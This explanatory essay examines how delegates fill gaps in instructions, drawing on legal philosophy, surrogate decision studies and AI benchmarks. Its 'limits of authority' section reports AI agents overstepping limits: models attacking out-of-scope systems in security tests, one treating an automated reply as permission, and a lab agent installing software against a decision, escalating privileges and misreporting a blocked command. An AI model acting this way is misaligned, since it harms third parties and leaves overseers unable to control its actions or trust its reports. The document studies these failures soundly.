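# Whether shared human background still helps an AI on superhuman tasks and in domains without human norms

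## How people fill gaps in instructions, and why their mistakes are forgiven

In delegation, a person or group (the principal) hands a task to another person or an AI system (the delegate). A housekeeper who tells a servant to "fetch some soupmeat" leaves nearly everything she wants unsaid. The errand usually goes well anyway because the servant knows the household and its habits, and if he brings home the wrong meat, the housekeeper will see it and send him back. AI systems now receive instructions just as short, but some of their work has no habits or customs around it, and some yields results that people cannot judge. This raises the question of how much a shared human background can still help in those cases.

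The soupmeat order comes from the jurist Francis Lieber, who used it in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, a nineteenth-century treatise on interpretation. He listed eight things that the servant has to work out for himself:

- he should go now, or once his other work allows, and if the order comes in the evening, the next day at the usual hour;
- the money she hands him is for the meat and is not a present;
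- he should buy the kind of meat that this house normally uses for soup;
- he should get the best he can for a fair price;
- he should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, and not somewhere needlessly far off;
- he should bring back the change;
- he should add nothing unpleasant or harmful to the meat;
- the meat is for the family and not for him.

Spelling all this out would still have left gaps. A "fair price" and a "convenient" stall would also need explaining, and Lieber saw no end to this. An editor's note in a later edition of his book gives a courtroom example. In 1838 a boiler exploded on the steamer Victoria on the Thames and killed a fireman. The coroner's jury recorded the death in a sentence that repeated "then and there" so often that it is hard to follow. The Court of Queen's Bench still found two fatal defects in it. The jury had not said when the explosion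 happened, and the words "instantly died" did not fix the time of the man's death.

A gap is a point that an instruction leaves open and the delegate must settle in order to act. A fill-in is the delegate's guess about what the principal would want at that point. Principal and delegate make and judge these guesses from a shared background, which is the knowledge, norms, concerns and sense of which things are alike that they have in common. Eskridge (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, writes that a housekeeper's order to a servant to fetch soupmeat seems plain because the two start from the same assumptions and those assumptions hold during the errand (for example, the butcher is open and has beef to sell). The principal's guesses matter too, because she decides how much to leave out. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, note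 that experienced people sometimes say too little because they misjudge what a junior colleague knows.

Contracts have the same problem. The parties cannot foresee everything that may happen, and agreeing on terms for many of the things they can foresee would cost more than it is worth, so real contracts are incomplete. In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that the objective a designer gives an AI is a kind of incomplete contract. When people make an agreement, culture and law supply implied terms where the written ones run out. The housekeeper never forbade the servant to spoil the meat, yet both understand that he is not free to do it. An AI has no access to such terms unless somebody builds it in, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers work out how to give AI the human ability to read an agreement in light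 of the culture and law around it.

They made this argument before today's language models, which pick up a good deal of custom from the human writing they learn from, so the argument now depends mostly on the "unless". Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that static documents such as constitutions cannot supply these customs, because societies keep changing their norms and an AI would have to follow the changes. People also enforce customs, and a servant who pockets the change knows he may lose his job. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, write that social norms and institutions make delegation to people "tolerably safe" and that they do not yet constrain AI agents in the same way.

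An AI can be intent aligned and still fill gaps in its instructions badly. Intent alignment, as the researcher Paul Christiano called it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), is the aim that an AI tries to do what its principal wants. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) describes an assistant who goes out to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, and argues that knowing the employer better would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one. The assistant also has to decide whether to ask first, which Christiano says depends on how much the choice matters, how sure the assistant is and how annoying the question would be. The assistant can misjudge this too. Whether intent alignment is a sufficient aim once such errors become serious is disputed.

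### Two conditions

Gaps in instructions do little harm when the delegate rarely fills them wrongly and the principal notices mistakes in time and can easily fix them. This depends on two conditions that are easy to confuse: the delegate's guess is probably close to what the principal wants, and a bad guess looks wrong to the principal while there is still time to correct it.

Errands like the servant's give little reason to doubt the first condition, but harder gaps give more. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, studied such gaps in the US Army, which teaches officers to state their intent so that subordinates can act on it when a plan breaks down. Four battalion commanders wrote orders for defending a sector, each with a statement of intent. Their sixteen company commanders then responded to two situations that the orders did not cover. In one, the company could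 no longer complete its own mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim; in the other, it had completed its mission easily and had to choose what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of 32 episodes, or 53 percent. Shattuck attributes three of those matches to coincidence. In three more, the subordinate had made a substantially different decision, which the commander accepted because the thinking was "along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

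These officers shared a profession, a doctrine and an employer. They had served under the same commander for anywhere from one week to 21 months, and the length of time made no visible difference. Thirty-two episodes is a small sample, and Shattuck designed the situations to depart from the plan, so his figures are not an error rate for ordinary orders.

There is more evidence from medicine. When patients can no longer make decisions, clinicians in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who has to say what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies that asked 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates about imagined illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice about 68 percent of the time. They were less accurate when the situation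 was less familiar. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the same review's figures as 79 percent for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58 percent for scenarios about dementia. If the choice is simply to accept or refuse a treatment, random guessing would be right half the time. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71 percent, with individual results ranging from 33 to 100 percent.

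Shalowitz and colleagues used surveys of the American public to make a crude rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4 percent. These were mostly the easier scenarios, and the evidence on whether discussing treatment beforehand makes surrogates more accurate is mixed (the 16-study review found no gain, while a 1994 study of 50 pairs, listed in the newer review, linked prior discussion to a 29 percent increase in accuracy). Still, the tie suggests that much of what a surrogate contributes is a sense of what people in general want, rather than knowledge of the particular patient, and an AI could plausibly acquire that sense too.

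People therefore guess quite well when a case is close to what is customary, and much worse when it is not. If delegation between people still tolerates mistakes, the second condition must be much of the reason.

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* counts how often, in conversation, one speaker signals trouble with what another has just said, as a servant might by asking "which butcher?" before setting out. In 48.5 hours of recordings in several languages, this happened 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes, and it occurred in every language sampled. The count includes only the problems that somebody raised, not those that went unmentioned. A surrogate has no such help, because the patient can neither answer a question nor object to the result.

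AI can weaken either condition. The first is at risk in a novel domain, where people have no settled norm or practice. Lieber's example is the word "highway" in laws older than railways, which leaves a reader to decide whether a railway is one. A delegate in that position has no custom to consult, so its guesses are likely to stray further from what the principal would want. The second is at risk in a superhuman task, whose results people cannot reliably judge without help. The AI's guesses there may be as good as ever, but people cannot easily tell the bad ones from the good. People who rely on a surgeon or an auditor are already partly in this position, though they have professional institutions to help them.

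The two threats can occur separately or together:

| | People can recognise a wrong fill-in | People cannot reliably recognise a wrong fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm exists** | Draft an e-mail that declines a client's invitation | Write security software too large for anyone to review |
| **No norm exists** | Write messages to a family in the voice of a dead relative | Decide what evidence would show that a new AI system is safe to deploy |

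The e-mail is like the request for soupmeat, because everyone knows roughly how to decline politely and the sender reads the draft before it goes out. The norm for the security software is also clear enough (it should protect the user and contain no hidden way in), but a violation could go unnoticed for years. No custom settles what a simulated grandfather may say about his granddaughter's divorce, but the family would know at once if he said something dreadful. The last task has neither a clear norm nor a quick way to notice mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes research of this sort, in which human approval is no sign that the work is correct, and warns that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone catches the error.

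The boundaries between the cells are not sharp, and the first condition can affect the second. The principal needs some idea of what a correct fill-in would look like to recognize a wrong one, and in a novel domain she may not have that idea until she sees the result.

### What a wrong guess costs

A small formula helps to compare the two threats. The expected loss at a single gap is

p × [d × r + (1 − d) × u]

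where p is the chance of a wrong fill-in, d the chance that somebody notices it in time, r the cost of repairing it and u the cost if it stands. A right fill-in costs nothing. A wrong one costs r if somebody catches it and u if nobody does. The formula and the numbers that follow are this report's own illustration, not measurements. They do correspond to traits that Tomašev and colleagues use to describe tasks: verifiability bears on d, reversibility on r, and criticality, meaning how bad a failure would be, on u.

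Suppose that a repair costs 1 and an uncorrected mistake costs 50.

| Situation | p | d | Working | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, visible errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × (0.9 + 5) | 0.59 |
| Novel domain, visible errors | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 × (0.9 + 5) | 2.36 |
| Familiar domain, hidden errors | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (0.1 + 45) | 4.51 |
| Novel domain, hidden errors | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 × (0.1 + 45) | 18.04 |

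Losing the norm multiplies the loss by four, losing sight of errors multiplies it by between seven and eight, and losing both multiplies it by about thirty. A p of 0.4 is plausible, since surrogates got about that share of the dementia scenarios wrong. Which of the two middle rows is worse depends on the stakes. With the same values of p, d and r, they are equally bad when u, the harm from an uncorrected mistake, is 7. Below that, the missing norm is worse. Noticing mistakes also helps less as r, the burden of repair, rises. If r is as high as u, the loss is p × u no matter how many mistakes the principal notices. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database and executing a financial trade as examples of acts that people cannot undo.

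The formula treats p and d as independent, which is probably too optimistic here. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the output. In their model, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, but checking takes the same effort whether or not there is an error to find. A more reliable AI therefore gives the worker less reason to check, and for some workers, the institution that depends on them ends up worse off after the AI improves. A small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can switch him abruptly from checked to unchecked delegation. This is a mathematical result about an idealised, rational worker, but the effect could matter. With the numbers above, if an AI's error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and its principal relaxes so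 far that d drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the expected loss rises from 0.59 to about 2.26.

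## How well AI systems fill gaps in familiar tasks

On familiar tasks, researchers can measure something close to p, the chance that a delegate fills a gap wrongly. They decide what a principal would normally want, leave it out of the instruction and see whether the AI does it anyway. When the AI fails, it may have lacked knowledge of the custom, the person or the situation. It may also have had the knowledge it needed and not acted on it, which is a failure of disposition. Giving the AI more information helps mainly with the first kind of failure.

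### Where a model's background comes from

A language model gets most of its background from human writing. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, including recipes, advice columns, court judgments and complaints about neighbours. A model predicts such text better if it has learned what people expect of one another, so it can pick up customs without anyone listing them. The record is uneven, though, because people seldom write down what they consider obvious.

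Developers then train the model on feedback. People or other models compare its answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This fills many gaps in advance. For example, if the raters like a short summary at the top, the model will tend to write one even when users don't ask for one.

Some developers also train on written principles, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic prefers explained principles to bare rules because it believes even narrow training can have broad effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping.

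Anthropic asks Claude to fill gaps in requests by interpreting them "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content. Anthropic also lists "background desiderata", which are unstated standards that an answer should meet and that the user might not mention even when describing her goals. For example, a programmer who asks Claude to fix code probably wants it to stay in the same programming language.

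Businesses that build products on Claude also leave things out of their instructions, often the reason for a rule. An airline might tell Claude not to discuss current weather with customers, even if they ask, which on its face withholds useful information. Anthropic compares Claude to a new employee who gets the same rule from a manager. The employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays, and would tell customers that he can't discuss the weather. Anthropic wants Claude to give businesses similar benefit of the doubt, even when it can't think of the reason for an instruction, but less of it the more harmful the instruction could be.

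The comparison works because the domain is familiar. People have written a lot about how companies behave and what worries them, so a model can plausibly know what the employee knows. But the employee probably has a manager nearby, whereas Anthropic tells Claude to assume by default that the business is not following the conversation, so a wrong guess about the rule could go unnoticed for some time. The constitution also describes only what Anthropic wants, and the company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

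### Guessing what a prompt leaves out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and left out the other ten. A model met the standard for a missing requirement if at least 98 percent of its answers satisfied it. The models met this strict standard in 41.1 percent of cases.

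The models did much better on format, at 70.7 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that preferences such as opening with a summary are close to universal, so developers have already trained models to meet them. The figure was 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a travel adviser mentioning visas only when the trip crosses a border. Human surrogates also did worse on less familiar cases.

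Most of these misses seem to have happened because the models didn't know what the developer wanted. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time. Some of the requirements were also matters of taste. Yang and colleagues kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important, so a model could "miss" something that most developers would not have wanted. The 41.1 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models satisfy real users.

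The correct guesses were also unstable across model updates. Performance fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who relied on getting skimmable text would have had no reason to ask for it in the prompt, and so no warning that it might disappear.

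Stating every requirement does not solve the problem either. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85 percent of them on average, and a smaller model, Llama 3.3, met about 80 percent. Lieber objected that nobody could finish writing a complete instruction, and for these models a longer instruction was also harder to follow.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well guess better. A model that cannot guess can also hedge, refuse or ask for clarification, which *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) lists among the common responses to incomplete requests. But asking only helps if the model notices that something is missing, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to detect ambiguity.

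### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether newer models notice that a custom applies while working on something else. They built 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each, a model sees its surroundings in the first person, receives an ordinary goal and replies with a sequence of actions. It can reach the goal with or without breaking a norm that the instruction does not mention. For example, it might cross a road at or away from the crosswalk, or fetch a friend's ball from somebody else's bedroom with or without asking. Each scene shows the evidence that makes the norm relevant, and Zhao and colleagues verified that each has a solution that satisfies both the goal and the norm.

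With no hint about norms, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in 24.7 percent. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they completed the task but broke the norm. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9 percent, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8 percent.

The broad reminder contains almost no information that the models lacked, since they surely know that traffic rules exist. Its effect suggests that they often know a norm without bringing it to bear. Zhao and colleagues looked into this further by giving Gemini 3 Pro some other kinds of help:

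| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal (%) | Followed the norm (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| A broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| A hint that a small trained model wrote from the image | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
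| The specific rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

Giving Gemini five general norms from a database made little difference, although nobody checked whether those norms fitted the scene. Describing the scene worked nearly as well as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Gemini's main difficulty is picking out the relevant visual evidence, not a lack of general knowledge about norms.

That is probably right, but some of their descriptions include more than the facts of the scene. The one for the bedroom scene includes an instruction for the model to consider whether it should go in, even though the door is open, which is close to stating the norm. The 67.1 percent may therefore be higher than the facts alone would produce.

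The lowest scores show a narrower fault than indifference to social norms, though still a real one in a household robot. Without a hint, no model ever returned a mop after cleaning the floor or washed a dish after eating from it. In both cases the duty comes after the goal, and a trial ends as soon as the model judges the task finished, so a model that treats the stated goal as the end of the task will always fail. The scenes are also synthetic and short, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their norms hold in every culture.

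Even when given the specific rule, the models broke it in more than a third of trials. According to an automated classifier, failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3 percent of trials with no hint to 12.5 percent with the specific rule. Failures in which the model gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent. Ignorance of the norm cannot explain most of these. Some may reflect poor planning, since a model can try to satisfy both the goal and the norm but manage only one.

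The failures without a hint are harder to classify. They stem partly from a lack of knowledge about the situation, because the models do not always take in what the image shows. But a reminder alone improves their results, which suggests a weak disposition too. The models can usually recall a norm when prompted, but they do not reliably look for one while pursuing a goal.

### The limits of authority

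Implied limits on authority are probably the hardest gaps in familiar work. A servant sent to buy meat knows that he may not take extra money from the drawer if the butcher has raised his price. Breaking such a limit, unlike ignoring a preference about format, often helps get the job done, so a delegate that tries hard to succeed has a reason to overlook it. Breaking it may also harm other people in ways that are difficult to undo. In a mild example from Anthropic's constitution, Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, and should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

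In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much more serious test, in which it gave OpenAI's models a security exercise inside a simulation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so ordinary users would not encounter these rates.

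AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated targets outside that list. The written limit left hardly any gap to fill in those runs. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked. A model that asks has apparently recognised that its authority is in question, so these cases look like failures of disposition.

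One serious doubt about that reading, and AISI's main reservation, is that a model may behave differently when it sees signs that its environment is simulated. If Astra thought the targets were simulated, it may have believed that they had no real owner who could object. That would be a judgement about the situation, and the test could not show what Astra would do if it believed the targets were real. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

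OpenAI's own testing ranks the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's commentary, quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. The tests evidently differ in important ways. Neither result is a general rate of overstepping, and a good score in one setting is weak evidence about another.

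Agents have also overstepped outside simulations. During an earlier evaluation in July 2026, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the activity was directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

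According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents apparently had to infer that the rest of the internet was off limits. A human security tester would hardly need to be told that being allowed to download tools doesn't mean being allowed to attack unrelated systems, and the agents also stayed within the limits in the great majority of runs.

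*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case in which an ordinary conversation led to the same kind of failure. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled daily operations for a research group at the University of Cincinnati. The agent had guidelines to "ask first" about anything it was uncertain of and to "be resourceful before asking". It had no rule for which instruction took priority, and none about installing software.

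One day the agent recommended installing a new software tool. A second AI agent, which reviewed its work, objected, and the head of the lab decided against installing the tool. The reviewing agent told the first agent to stand down, and it acknowledged the message. Six hours later the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The first agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. He replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool with his approval, and started at once.

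The agent installed 107 unwanted components and overwrote its own skill registry. Each time a step failed, it tried something that required more privileges, until the system blocked an administrator command. The head of the lab noticed after twelve minutes and told it to stop, which it did. The next day, the reviewing agent found and removed one unauthorized package, but only a forensic review days after the incident found the rest of the damage. In its report to the reviewing agent, the first agent described the blocked command as missing software.

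This is a single incident in a lab that gave its agent very free access, and Cuadros, who built the system, was also a participant. He and Maiga think the agent gave a general instruction to be resourceful more weight than a specific instruction not to install the tool. They accept that careless engineering, or a general weakness in handling conflicting instructions, may explain much of it. On any of these explanations, the agent knew the relevant fact, because it had acknowledged the stand-down that same day. The one thing it clearly didn't know was how the head of the lab used the word "continué", and that mistake would have done almost no harm if the agent had waited for him to confirm.

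## How people extend norms to situations that have none

Customs already covered the tasks in these tests. When no custom covers a case, people can usually still act through norm extension, which means deciding how an existing norm or concept applies to a case it was not made for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards much of philosophy as this kind of work. An AI in a novel domain would have to extend norms roughly as its principal would.

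### Why rules run out

In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann said that a word has open texture if a situation could arise in which its users would not know whether to apply it, however clear its use has been so far. He imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Open texture differs from vagueness because people already disagree about how many grains make a heap, whereas the use of "gold" is clear until the strange metal turns up. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument that no set of rules can fix a term's use for every possible situation, because nobody can envisage them all. For example, "mother" was a clear word until one woman could supply the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up.

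Waismann took much of this from Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts he had read. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* includes the criticism that Waismann did not properly separate questions about what a word means from those about what people can know. The difference matters to a delegate because it can investigate a missing fact, but no investigation of the three women will reveal which is the "real" mother.

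The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that law can work through general rules only because ordinary people share a "widely diffused capacity" to recognise what falls under them. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars. In a 1958 lecture, quoted on Harvard's *legal theory* page, he had already said that it is less clear whether the rule covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He called the clear cases the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

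Hart thought that lawmakers cannot foresee every case and so have not fully settled what they want. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet and were thinking of cars. They had not decided whether to give up some quiet so that children could drive electric toy cars. When a child arrives with one, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite. Similarly, when a delegate in a novel domain meets a case its instructions don't cover, the principal may have no existing wish for it to discover.

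Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, objected that even a rule's core cases can be uncertain. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that a rule against vehicles in the park was meant to exclude it. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never decide a case by itself, as *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts. That seems too strong, since nobody has to think about the rule's purpose to know that the family car must stay outside. Fuller could reply that people do consider the purpose there, but too quickly to notice. Either way, a delegate that follows only the words will sometimes go wrong in cases that look easy.

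People mostly extend a word in the same way, which is puzzling if rules cannot guarantee it. The philosopher Stanley Cavell found an explanation in Wittgenstein. People who learned the word "feed" from cats and lions understand what it means to feed a parking meter. In Cavell's view, nothing ensures this. People carry words into new contexts alike because they share interests, feelings and a sense of humour, and because the same things strike them as outrageous or similar. Hertzberg's *In the midst of language* quotes Cavell as saying that a "form of life", rather than universals or rules, connects words to what people mean by them.

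Cavell also thought that a phrase can keep its dictionary meaning in a strange setting and still lose its point. He writes that we then lose "what we mean in using" the words (quoted in Conant 2005, *Stanley Cavell's Wittgenstein*). For example, when a simulation of a dead man writes "I am proud of you", every word is familiar, but it is unclear what anyone means by the sentence.

Cavell does not measure how far shared reactions extend, and his account does not rule out that an outsider could learn them. But if he is right, nobody can write these reactions down as a rule for a delegate to follow.

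### Three methods applied to one case

People reason about new cases in several ways, and the simulated grandfather can illustrate three of them. Suppose a family uses an AI system to write messages in their dead grandfather's voice, based on his letters. His granddaughter writes that she is getting divorced and asks what he thinks. He died before she married, but in one old letter he called divorce a disgrace. The family's instructions do not mention divorce.

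**Analogy.** The delegate looks for similar cases that people already know how to judge, then decides which similarity matters most. Reading the old letter aloud would be honest, if unkind. Forging a new one would be wrong because the granddaughter would think he wrote it. An actor playing him could invent lines because everyone knows actors do. The messages resemble a performance because she knows a machine writes them, but they also resemble a letter because she is asking a sincere question and may take the answer to heart. Listing these similarities doesn't establish which matters most, so the delegate needs the shared sense Cavell describes of what resembles what.

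To reason from a norm's **purpose**, the delegate picks out the norm that seems to apply, asks what it is for, and checks whether the proposed act would defeat that purpose. The norm against putting words in other people's mouths protects the supposed speaker from false reports and protects listeners who might rely on them. Even a kind invented verdict on the divorce would defeat both purposes, while quoting the old letter with its date would not defeat either. However, the family set up the messages for comfort, which the quotation would hardly provide. The method works well only when the delegate knows which purpose should take priority.

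**Imagined agreement.** The delegate works out who is affected, what each person wants, and what terms they would accept if they could talk it over. The grandfather might have refused to let a machine judge his granddaughter in his name, but been glad for it to pass on what he wrote about getting through hard times. She might accept that if the message made clear that he never wrote about her divorce. They might also agree that she should see the harsh letter only if she asks for it. The weakness is that he cannot confirm any of this, and the surrogates often guessed wrong even about their own relatives.

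Purpose and imagined agreement both count against inventing a verdict, which is a reason to trust the letter analogy over the actor analogy. The harsh letter is still a problem, because reading it to her would be honest, but the imagined agreement would be to withhold it until she asks.

### Experiments on breaking rules

Several psychologists have tested whether people reason in these ways. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the norm against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed attention checks. Each person read short stories set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, and judged whether it was acceptable for someone to go to the front. Participants also estimated how long this would delay the line, who would gain or lose, and what would happen if everyone could do the same.

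Some of the stories show why a simple rule is not enough. A customer who wants tap water or a replacement for a dropped spoon can probably get it without waiting. A customer who wants a soda probably cannot, even though serving him may take no longer. Awad and colleagues suggest that people recognise such exceptions by thinking about outcomes or about what others would agree to. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related set of cases for testing language models. The cases differ in whether an act defeats the rule's purpose, who benefits and who suffers.

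Everyone has stood in a line, so people might just remember the answer. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, therefore invented situations that participants were unlikely to have encountered. In these, a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to a neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. The ordinary rule is that only the owner may alter it. But if the sum is large enough, the neighbour might happily accept a blue house in return for a share of the money. Levine and colleagues call imagining such a negotiation "virtual bargaining".

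In the first study, 360 people each judged ten kinds of damage, from a painted mailbox to a demolished house. Depending on the group, the stranger offered between $100 and $1 million, or threatened to kill Hank's son. Another 100 people estimated how much money an owner would want in return for each kind of damage. Participants were more willing to let Hank accept when the offer was high and the damage slight, as the bargaining theory predicts, but 59.7 percent rejected every case they saw.

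The rest may have been willing because they wanted to produce the most benefit overall, or because they cared about the neighbour's welfare in a general way. The second study was designed to separate these motives from bargaining. In it, Hank picks a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and cannot reach him before deciding whether to paint his house for $1 million. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house somebody else painted by mistake. If general concern for others were the reason to pay, Carol would have as good a claim to the money as Steve, and a charity might have a better one.

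Of the 163 people in the analysis, 42.3 percent said Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and 41.7 percent said he should refuse. About 10 percent wanted him to pay both Steve and Carol. Nobody chose to pay only Carol, and 1.8 percent chose charity. These answers are good evidence that many people who allow the exception do so because they think Steve would accept the deal.

A third study described the neighbour either as reasonable or as someone who would probably refuse even if the deal left him better off. The first version, with 145 people in the analysis, was inconclusive. In a repeat with 582, people were clearly more likely to tell Hank to accept and share the money when the neighbour was described as reasonable. So they were thinking at least partly about the particular person, as a delegate must also do.

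The strict participants are harder to interpret. They may have believed that rules allow no exceptions, or imagined an angrier neighbour. Levine and colleagues also warn that people can skew an imagined bargain in their own favour, as Hank would if he decided that his neighbour secretly wanted bleach on the lawn. A delegate that would gain from reading its instructions generously could make the same mistake.

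Imagining a negotiation is also difficult when thousands of people are affected. One shortcut is to ask "What if everyone felt free to do that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this universalization and study it in situations where no rule exists yet. In their main example, twenty people fish sustainably in a lake when a powerful new hook becomes available. Up to two people can use it harmlessly, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. The question is whether it is acceptable for one man to start using the hook.

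Their model compares the total benefit if nobody uses the hook, U(0), with the benefit if all n people who want to use it do so, U(n):

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here τ is how strongly the difference affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards permission or prohibition. The man may use the hook if only two people want it, but not if ten do, even if the other nine will hold back. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, experiments of this kind found that both adults and children make judgments consistent with universalization. In a separate study, people considered several reasons why acts such as overfishing are wrong. 77 percent of responses endorsed "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", while only 20 percent endorsed the reason that the act had harmed someone.

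### Who owns the sky

Thomas Causby and his family raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport in Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 the US military began using the airport. Landing bombers crossed the farm at 83 feet, 18 feet above the tallest tree. The noise and lights kept the family awake and sent the chickens flying into the walls, which killed about 150 of them. The Causbys gave up the business and sued, arguing that the government had taken their property and that the Constitution required it to pay.

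An old legal doctrine held that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the sky. This caused little trouble for centuries, because a neighbour could intrude on the space above somebody's land only with something like an overhanging building. Aircraft made the doctrine unworkable, even though its wording was clear. The wording covers a plane at 10,000 feet, but the doctrine was not meant to prevent such flights. Lon Fuller's example of a truck mounted as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles shows the same mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose.

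The Supreme Court had never decided such a case. In *United States v. Causby* (1946, reproduced on FindLaw), Justice William Douglas wrote that the doctrine "has no place in the modern world". If it still held, he argued, every flight across the country would expose the operator to countless trespass lawsuits, and "common sense revolts at the idea". This reasoning is close to universalization, since one landowner's lawsuit would do little harm, but aviation could not survive if every landowner felt free to sue. It also relied on the fact that, by 1946, Congress had long since declared the air a public highway, twenty years earlier, and people took flying for granted. Judges who had never seen an aeroplane might have found the opposite answer equally sensible.

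Douglas accepted part of the owner's claim. He reasoned that landowners need control of the air just above their land to enjoy it, since without that control they could not put up a building, plant a tree or even run a fence. He concluded that an owner has at least as much of the space above the ground as he can occupy or use in connection with the land.

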